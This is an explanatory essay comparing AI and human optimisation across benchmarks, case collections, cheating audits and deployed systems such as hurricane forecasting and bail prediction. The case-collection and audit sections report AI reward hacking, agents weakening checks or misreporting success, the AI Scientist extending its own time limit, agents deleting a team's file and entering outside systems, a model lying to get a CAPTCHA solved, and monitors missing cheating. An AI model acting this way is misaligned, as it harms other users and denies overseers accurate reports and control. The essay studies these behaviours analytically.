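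Asking a model to behave like a person did not reliably bring its answers closer to people's. The researchers tested a prompt that told each model to act as a human participant, along with low and medium reasoning settings. With medium reasoning, the prompt brought GPT slightly closer to people. Without the prompt, raising Claude's reasoning from low to medium moved it slightly further from them. Neither change consistently made the answers more varied, and on average they became slightly less varied.

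The study tested only Americans recruited online, three models, one human-persona prompt and puzzles small enough to list every solution, limits that the paper acknowledges. All the answers compared were correct, so the study is good evidence that models choose differently from people between equal alternatives. It does not show whether the same happens with medical or scientific problems, which the paper proposes for future research.

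### Shape and texture

Pictures can also show which features people and machines rely on. Given an ordinary photograph of an elephant, a person who looks at the outline and a network that looks at the skin will give the same answer. To find out which cue each relies on, researchers make pictures in which outline and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin.

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and convolutional neural networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Convolutional networks were then the standard type for recognising images, and these had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People usually named the object that matched the shape, while the networks more often named the one that matched the texture. For several years this was a standard example of machines reaching the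 same answers as people for different reasons.

More recent work has found problems with the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) identifies three:

- The "texture" also contained colours and pieces of outline from the second object.
- It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it to see.
- People answered by clicking on buttons with small icons of the objects, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

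The last of these shows that giving people and machines the same pictures does not guarantee that they have the same task, since the networks, unlike the people, had no icons to click on.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measured how far people agreed about what the pictures showed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement about texture in the older pictures was only 0.29. In a new set with clearer cues, it was 0.79 for texture and 0.98 for shape. Networks trained on ImageNet recognised the new textures 63% of the time and the new shapes 46% of the time, so they could use both texture and shape.

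A network that follows texture when the cues conflict may still have detected the shape, according to *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026). The paper says that the older test shows which cue a network follows in a conflict, not how much it relies on each in ordinary recognition. A network can also score higher for shape without getting better at recognising shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raised the scores, although the objects' outlines were unchanged.

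The preference for texture also depends on how a network learns. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training modelled on how human sight develops. When a picture's shape and texture conflict, children aged four to six choose the shape 88% of the time. Networks trained this way came close to the human level, even with a fairly small set of 280,000 images. Babies see poorly at first, which hides fine textures but leaves large outlines visible. If imitating this poor early vision is why the training works, the result supports Griffiths's view that human limits shape human habits, and shows that engineers can give a machine a human habit by imposing the limit that produces it.

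The original networks and people did answer differently when texture and shape conflicted. But part of the measured gap came from the pictures and response buttons used in the tests, and part from the networks' training, which engineers can change. The claim that networks rely on texture and people rely on shape is therefore too simple.

### Simulated military crises

Experts may disagree about the right decision in a military crisis even afterwards, whereas researchers can check the answers to puzzles and picture tasks. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts to play a war game in teams, about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In separate runs, language models simulated the teams' responses. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they changed significantly when the scenario changed.

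Other researchers had language models play against each other. According to *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), the models tended to escalate conflicts, entered arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. A game played only by models can reveal dangerous behaviour, but it can't show that people would behave differently, so Lamparth and colleagues' experiment is more useful for that comparison.

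Greater aggression in war games is hard to classify. In Diplomacy, an AI system's risky openings raised its average score, but a war game has no agreed score, so a threat that prevents a war may look the same at the time as one that starts it. Human experts also face no real losses in a fictional war, and a model that writes a whole team's responses may leave out the disagreement that would restrain a real team. As early as 1979, Brewer and Blair argued that computer simulations of crises could mislead policymakers because they leave out much of what makes real crises complicated.

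The models' sensitivity to the scenario is also open to interpretation, because a good adviser should react to changes that matter, such as a new threat, and ignore those that don't, such as the reflection of a Sudoku board, which people mostly ignored. The models in these experiments are now at least two years old, so the results are weak evidence about what current models would recommend.

### Diagnosis and the cost of tests

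Medical cases with a known diagnosis let researchers check both the answer and how a person or AI system reached it. Microsoft published a comparison of doctors and AI systems on such cases in *Science* in October 2026. An earlier version, Nori, Daswani and colleagues' *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the method in detail. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that each begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

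A language model with access to the full case file answers the questions and reports test results. If someone orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ordered, the model makes up a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available", which revealed that the request was off track. A second model scores the final diagnosis on a scale written by physicians, and another program estimates what the tests would cost.

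Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, one picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. Another objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the panel's work.

In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the cases. General physicians were right in 22% without reference materials and 36% when allowed to use textbooks and search the internet, according to 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The gap was smaller in a separate study that gave an OpenAI model and physicians the records of emergency patients. The model was right or close in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms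 doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

In the 2025 version, the 21 doctors could not look anything up. They averaged about 12 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. They saw only the 56 newest cases, while the figures for the AI systems below cover all 304.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model | 49.3% | $2,745 |
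| o3, a stronger OpenAI model | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

On its own, o3 was far more accurate than the doctors but cost more than twice as much, because it ordered tests that seemed reasonable without weighing how informative each would be for its price. With a panel and a budget, it was slightly more accurate than it had been alone, at less than a third of the cost. Its high spending therefore depended on whether anyone had told it to keep costs down and given it a procedure for doing so.

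One patient in the study, who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered from the start that the patient might have taken something poisonous in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

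Like the panel, doctors list possible diagnoses, ask colleagues to challenge them and weigh the price of a scan. The panel can do all of this for every patient, because running the model cost about 15 cents per case. Tests were far more expensive, so in terms of rational metareasoning it was worth doing a lot of thinking before each one. This is less true for a busy doctor, because an extra hour of a doctor's time is expensive too.

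The comparison is less even than the headline figures suggest. The doctors were generalists, and 박 cites a comment in TechCrunch, a technology news site, that hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams. The rise from 22% to 36% with reference materials also suggests that part of the gap came from access to knowledge. Every patient in the journal's cases was ill, often with something rare. Suspecting a common illness first therefore works badly on these cases, though it works well in a clinic. A system that suspects rare diseases too readily would alarm many healthy people, but Nori and colleagues could not measure this because their cases included no healthy patients.

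The price of a test is also only a proxy for its burden on the patient. Nori and colleagues mention pain, risk and waiting time, but their estimates did not measure these directly. EconoTimes noted in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the *Science* results came from a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients.

### Right answers that looked wrong

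Researchers usually mark a machine's answer against an expert's, which works only if the expert is right. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 research problems whose answers nobody had published. Many physicists adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One, for example, changed a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one. A leading expert in the field could typically solve a problem in about a day or less. Each answer had to be hard to guess, and had to be a number or short list of numbers so that a computer could check it.

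OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, the experts' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in each case.

A better alternative had looked like a mistake because it disagreed with the answer key, and this will happen more often as systems become stronger. Suppose an expert's solutions are wrong 6% of the time, a weak system's are wrong half the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 problems they disagree about 530 times, and the system is right and the expert wrong in only 30 of them, so it is sensible to assume that the system made the mistake. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, they disagree about 79 times,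 and the system is right and the expert wrong in 59 of them, so someone who still blamed the system each time would be wrong about three times in four.

Checking only the answers on which the expert and the system disagree misses errors they share, because nobody rechecks answers that match. Shared errors are more likely when both rely on the same faulty paper.

Microsoft's diagnosis study had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Physicians checked a sample of the automatic marks and disagreed with five. In four of those cases, they thought a correct diagnosis had been marked as incorrect. Physicists can settle a dispute by redoing the calculation, but a diagnosis can be harder to check, and a decision in a war game may not have a calculation to redo.

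Astra also made real errors. The problem it failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the intended solution stretches the meaning of some words in the question. Without access to the web, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly rejected two of them as impossible. Some of the weaker models made errors that an expert would have spotted at once. On the spacetime problem, two of them found the original paper and used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

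Each problem had only one right answer, so Astra's score is not evidence that it optimises differently from people. A difference may be more likely to appear when there is no set problem. Chandra and colleagues say that a good researcher who finds a question too hard will look for a simpler one that is still interesting, and that current AI systems are not good at this. When asked to suggest new problems, the systems concentrate on details that physicists may find dull. The team bases this on its own experience and conversations, and has not measured it.

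## Case collections and audits: unexpected designs and exploited loopholes

Tests with one right answer can't reveal solutions that nobody thought to ask for, so most of the evidence about them comes from case reports, in which researchers describe something unexpected their system did. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) appears to have been the first published collection of these reports. Its cases come from digital evolution, where programs or simulated creatures improve through random variation and selection. Researchers in the field had told each other such stories for years but rarely published them, because they usually just fixed the bug and changed the experiment.

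Dharna and colleagues followed it in 2026 with a collection that covers the rest of AI research. Sixteen of their 26 accounts are new, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model would deceive or threaten people, because they wanted surprises that turned up while researchers were working on something else.

### How cases reach a collection

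A well-documented case proves that something can happen, but the collection can't show how often it does, because it includes only surprising cases. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and wrote directly to researchers they thought had a good one. Nobody would have sent in an expected result, such as a robot learning to walk on its feet. The collection therefore makes surprises look more typical than they are, but it also misses most of them, because many go unrecorded.

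Larger collections have the same problem. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 unverified reports by users of AI agents, taken from public posts and sorted by a language model. The model labelled 6% of all the reports as reward hacking and rated 41% of them as harmless. The 6% is a share of complaints rather than of uses. If the people who complained had run a million sessions in total, the reports would cover about 0.4% of them, or 0.004% if they had run 100 million. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that tests agents, includes 18 incidents from the organisation's own tests but leaves out some of the cheating found in those tests.

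Stories also change as people retell them. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Press coverage presented this as the model's own scheme. The testers' report shows that the model came up with only the lie about its eyesight, while the testers suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and typed in the model's messages.

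When unrelated methods find the same trick, the cause is probably the task and not a peculiarity of one method. A person who knew only the scoring rule might find it too. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, scoring them on how fast their centre of mass moved horizontally. They grew into tall towers and fell over instead of walking. Reinforcement learning later produced similar bodies in another simulator. With one evolutionary method, a six-legged robot moved upside down without using its feet, and with a different method, a simulated humanoid learned to slide along on its hips.

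### Ten dimensions from two crystals

Mario Krenn's program for quantum optics produced the clearest example of a useful surprise, a design that he at first thought impossible. Krenn was looking for experiments that produce complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link that makes the states of separate particles match. Two photons that are either both red or both green have two-dimensional entanglement, and a third possible colour makes it three-dimensional.

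The program could calculate what each laser, crystal and beam splitter in the laboratory did to light. It combined virtual parts at random, calculated the outcome, and saved any useful arrangement as a part for later attempts. People reuse partial solutions in much the same way. Griffiths attributed that habit to the limits of the human brain, but it also helped a computer, because there were far too many combinations to try them all.

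Krenn allowed the program two crystals, expecting each to produce one pair of photons with three possible colours. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, which he took to be the upper limit. A week later the program had found a ten-dimensional state. In its design, either the first crystal produces all four photons or the second does, and the photons are in a superposition of both possibilities. Their origin is therefore another property that can link them. Krenn's limit was correct for designs in which each crystal makes its own pair, but he had not restricted the program to those designs.

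The physicist Leonard Mandel used the underlying technique in the early 1990s, but nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. Once Krenn and his co-authors understood the design, they extended it to many other cases by hand. They also counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers under graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Physicists now translate questions about such experiments into graph theory. Several groups have observed some of the predicted effects in the laboratory.

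The result was new and exceeded what an expert had thought possible. The approach was less unusual because it used a human technique in a new way, and a physicist who remembered Mandel's experiment might have thought of it. The program found this approach by trying combinations that Krenn's assumption would have ruled out.

### A circuit that used the room

Some designs are harder to understand. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose signal repeats at a steady rate, on a board of programmable switches and transistors. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that normally set that rate. Circuits scored higher for producing any measurable output, for a frequency near 25,000 cycles per second, and for staying steady over a sample of two thousandths of a second, long enough for about 50 cycles.

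One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but on an oscilloscope its signal fluctuated rapidly. Engineers normally give every component a definite job, so that someone else can work out the design from its parts, but this circuit's parts didn't explain its score. Bird and Layzell eventually found that it had become a radio receiver, using the board's printed tracks as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

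The circuit contained no working oscillator, so it differed from human work in both the result and the way it was reached. It exploited a loophole that depended on the objects in the room. Evolved hardware is not always like this. Dharna and colleagues mention evolved antennas that have flown in space.

Designers can make a machine's answer easier to understand by changing what it searches for. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, worked on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. A language model wrote short programs that ranked the points, other software built a set from each ranking, and an automatic check measured it. Because the answers were programs, the researchers could read them. They noticed that some good programs treated positions alike if the positions' numbers left the same remainder when divided by four.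 They guessed that even larger sets would have this symmetry, so they restricted the search to sets that had it. This led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound for the problem.

### Proofs that people simplified

In October 2026, AI systems overturned several standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard methods take roughly *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers had widely assumed that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered it to 1.9992. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams said that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

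For a billion numbers, *n*^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new method would save less than 2% of the steps even without any overhead. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the method to halve the work. The result still matters because many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on the old assumption.

The other problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether a set of logical conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be true at once. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed grows exponentially, so each extra variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor above one. OpenAI released an AI-written refutation with a computer-checked proof on 26 October. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm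 for 3-SAT* (October 2026). One of its models had found the core algorithm ten days earlier without human input.

These results were certainly new, but a theorem is equally true whoever proves it. Experts could take the proofs apart and rebuild them more simply almost at once, which suggests that much of the strangeness was in their form. The shortest solutions to a Rubik's cube, by contrast, have no short explanation. Mathematicians also routinely simplify one another's first proofs, so clumsy first versions are not unique to machines.

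Following a proof is much easier than finding one, however, and people had not found these. They may have lacked the ideas, or they may have had little reason to look. A researcher who believes a hypothesis is unlikely to spend years trying to refute it, while a laboratory can have a model try with only some computing time, even if success is unlikely. By the standards of rational metareasoning, the same attempt would be unreasonable for the person but reasonable for the laboratory. If this is why people had not found the proofs, people and machines would differ in which problems they attempt, even if they solve them by similar means.

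### The boat that never finished

A well-known loophole in AI research comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained a system on the score, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

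That comparison is limited because the people and the system had different objectives. Most people who play the game try to win the race, but a player paid for each target hit might circle the lagoon too. People inferred much of the goal from their general knowledge of races, and the score captured little of it. For this reason, OpenAI suggested teaching such systems from human demonstrations.

Language models learn from human text and so have much of the knowledge that the boat lacked, but loopholes have persisted. In one experiment, researchers used a language model's judgements of progress to train a player of NetHack, a dungeon game. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The player passed the automatic success check in 40% of games without ever going down. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations in the game, and waited until a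 monster beside it looked like the Oracle, which the check counted as reaching the real one.

The AI Scientist, a system that plans experiments, runs them and writes papers, had a two-hour limit for each experiment. When one took too long, it edited its own code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. A researcher might well ask for more time, but the developers objected because the system had changed a limit that was theirs to set.

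Current models can also describe a shortcut as forbidden and then take it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. Unlike the boat's system, which had no source for what people wanted beyond an objective that left it out, these models had that information and still took the shortcut.

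### How often agents cheat

Audits can show more than case reports because they count every attempt, including the ordinary ones. Rogero reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. In 2025, METR gave a model the same task with different instructions. The model hacked the task in 80% of attempts with the original wording, and in 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added. The rate was 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only the methods the designer had probably intended. In a batch of 20 attempts, the difference between 80% and 95% would be only three attempts, so the order of the prompts means little, but none of them brought the rate near zero.

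Rogero also reports three audits from 2026. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. Cursor, which makes programming software, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a standard coding test to see whether the model had found solutions ready-made. Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work.

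AISI used cybersecurity exercises in which a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. It counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or against its rules and was meant as a shortcut to the goal. A language model acted as a monitor, reading the record of every run and flagging such attempts, successful or not. AISI compared the monitor's verdicts with cases that people had identified, and treats the rates as minimums because the monitor can miss cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs and that the highest rate was 14.1%, or 67 runs, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

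The widest range comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. The company tested 20 models on the same 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For instance, one agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

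OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Gray Swan averages over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A score of 4.1% could therefore mean a little cheating in many scenarios or a lot in one.

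| Who measured it | What they counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Attempts with reward hacking | Attempts at one task, for each of five prompts | 70–95% |
| METR, early 2026 | Attempted reward hacking | Attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at MirrorCode tasks | About 80% |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Ready-made solutions | Successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 63% |
| AISI, 2026 | Detected attempts to cheat | 475 runs per model | Up to 14.1% |
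| Transluce, August 2026 | Severe lying or weakening of checks | Real coding sessions | Nearly 2% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Runs with cheating | All runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8–62.8% |

### Why the rates are not comparable

Each audit used different models and tasks and counted different things, so the table doesn't show that cheating fell from 80% to 2% during 2026, or that METR's models were worse than AISI's. Cursor's 63% is a share of successful attempts. If 500 of the 731 attempts had succeeded, that would be 315 attempts, or 43% of the total. Looking up a known solution is cheating only if the purpose is to test whether the model can work it out, since a programmer at work would usually be right to use a ready-made fix.

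The comparison between models in Gray Swan's tracker is sounder because every model faced the same scenarios, though different scenarios might change the ranking. The audits Rogero reviews have conflicting results even on whether more capable models cheat more often.

The set-up of a test can alone greatly change how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026) found this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid told agents in teams that their work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before anyone had submitted anything, 33% cheated. Of those who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. On a new problem with no submissions on record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again,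 compared with 32% of those that had not. An auditor who tests agents one at a time might therefore get a very different rate from one who tests them in teams.

Detection adds more uncertainty. NIST says its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute rates for any model. Asking the models doesn't solve this, because in AISI's tests they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning helps only sometimes. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward hacks came with an explicit rationale, but AISI found that models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning.

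An AI judge can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that attributed advanced skills to simple, unrelated code, and the second model copied those skills into its labels. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code.

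*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that software, rather than a judge, can record when an agent uses one. This makes the count much more reliable. But how often agents use the loopholes depends on how tempting and easy to find they are, and real tasks may have fewer loopholes or better hidden ones.

The rates in the table describe AI agents only, so they don't show that agents cheat more than people. A fair comparison would give programmers the same tasks, instructions and chance of getting away with cheating. People in such a study might worry more about their reputations. They would also get tired and could try far fewer shortcuts in an afternoon.

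### Tests that reached real systems

In several tests in 2026, agents went beyond their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Rogero describes a July incident in which OpenAI models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on their tests. In an AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service. AISI found no damage or leaked information. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online.

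Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own between July and September. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged their behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what it intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

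These cases combine a factual mistake with something closer to exploiting a loophole. The mistake is taking a real system for a simulated one, and the humans who said it was a simulation share the blame. Disregarding signs that the system is real is closer to exploiting a loophole, because it gives success at the task more weight than the harm if the signs are right. A careful human tester would probably have stopped to ask. Anthropic's verdict on recklessness is more convincing because it is unfavourable to the company. Its finding about concealment would be stronger if outsiders had reached it too. After the Hugging Face incident, METR researchers did investigate independently.

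### Telling discoveries from loopholes

In some runs of FunSearch, the system that improved the known cap sets, the programs it produced found the checker's correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier. The same search, using the same score, had produced both a mathematical discovery and a cheat. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' view that Move 37 and the flipped block lie on one spectrum, with no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. They add that a researcher who only wants to know how well an algorithm can raise a score may count the flipped block as a success, while someone who wants the blocks stacked will not.

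People tell unexpected designs from exploited loopholes with a second check that the search could not influence. Krenn and his adviser worked through the physics. A proof checker tests every step of a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. In another of Dharna and colleagues' cases, a system learned to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game, and moved in ways that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. The trick did not work in the real game, which showed the researchers that it relied on a flaw in the imitation. Testing the evolved radio in a room without computers would have exposed it in the same way.

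Human judges can also be the weak point in a check. A simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while people watched through a single camera. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, so that people could tell hovering from grasping.

Such a check is easy to arrange when someone has thought of what might go wrong, but much harder when the missing requirement is a fact about somebody else. The agent that deleted the 9,100-megabyte file did free up the space, so it would have passed a check on free space. Only the team that still needed the file was certain to notice the problem.

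## Systems in use: forecasts, medicine, courts, prices and trading

Once a system is in use, its objective may leave out the interests of patients, defendants or customers, and the harm to them can be worse than a lost file. Data from such systems can show how differences between AI and human optimisation harm or benefit people in practice. The data are weaker evidence about causes, because hardly anyone assigns real cases to a person or a machine at random, and the person has often seen the machine's answer first. Objectives also vary in how fully they capture what people want. A hurricane forecaster wants to know where a storm will go, which everyone can later check, but a central bank wants a stable financial system, and nobody can write down in advance everything that will require.

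### Hurricane forecasts

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position up to five days ahead. After the season, staff measure how far each forecast position was from the actual one. People and machines are both meant to forecast the position accurately, and this distance measures most of that accuracy.

Traditional weather models start from current conditions and solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Google DeepMind's model also starts from current conditions but applies patterns it learned from nearly 20 terabytes of weather data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 were as accurate as other models' two-day forecasts. The model uses data on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, about 100 times coarser than the grids of traditional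 models, although meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine spatial detail. Google DeepMind says that nobody fully understands why the coarser data is enough.

In 2025 the model slightly beat the official track forecasts in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and beat them in the eastern Pacific from 48 to 120 hours ahead, according to the Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). It did better in 2026. Up to 6 September it beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days and roughly matched them on wind strength, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) found it still ahead on track in mid-October. Few of the cases came from the Atlantic, where NOAA's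 *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms, one of them a hurricane.

These scores compare a machine with forecasters who themselves work from the output of many models. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, said in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that in 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of the blended forecasts they consult. A forecaster who wanted only the best distance score could have stayed close to DeepMind's track.

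Forecasters also want their forecasts to be steady. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors overall than the official forecast, but its predicted track swung back and forth while the official one moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the scores, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A mayor can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. The Center therefore gives up some accuracy for consistency, and part of the accuracy gap between it and the model comes from this slightly different objective. It isn't clear how large a part, and a 30% gap seems a lot to explain this way.

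The difference in method is useful to forecasters. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the physics-based and AI models make different types of error, which helps forecasters judge how uncertain a forecast is. The difference also helps when they blend forecasts. If two models each typically miss by 100 miles, their average typically misses by about 71 miles when their errors are unrelated, but still by 100 miles when they always make the same error.

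For Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, physics-based models favoured a weaker, slower storm that would land near Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models favoured a stronger, faster one further east. Isaias struck Destin, Florida. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, whereas the main physics-based systems predicted it at least a day too late. But AI models also differ from one another. In 2025 the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well, but its forecasts of wind strength were worse than a simple estimate from past storms.

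### Bail decisions in New York

Under New York law, a bail judge deciding whether a defendant should await trial at home or in jail is supposed to consider only whether the person would return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict this from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, using cases from 2008 to 2013. It predicted that the riskiest 1% of defendants would very often fail to appear. Judges released nearly half of them, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

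Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so a prediction about that defendant can't be checked the way a storm forecast can. The researchers first dealt with this by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so the two judges see similar defendants. The records show what the lenient judge's 90 did next, so researchers can let the algorithm pick ten of them to jail, count the missed court dates this would have prevented, and compare the result with the strict judge's.

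Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number in order of the algorithm's predicted risk would have cut missed dates by 32.9%. Judges using those predictions could also have achieved the original 18.7% reduction by jailing only 6.3 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth.

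This method can only add people to the group that judges jailed. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm ranked everyone, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to simulate releasing people whom judges had jailed. They assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. On that assumption, the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These estimates would be too high if judges jailed people for good reasons that the records omit, such as something they noticed in the courtroom. The results stayed broadly similar even when the researchers assumed that such unrecorded information mattered a great deal.

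Much of the algorithm's advantage seems to come from consistency. The researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges by predicting whether they would release a defendant with given characteristics. Ranking defendants by this prediction worked much better than the judges' actual decisions. So when judges departed from their usual practice, they were on average reacting to something irrelevant, perhaps a defendant's appearance or their own mood. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, also beat the judges, though the newer algorithm's gain was 25% larger. These results are good evidence that a machine can predict better than judges, but they give little reason to believe it must think very differently from people to do so.

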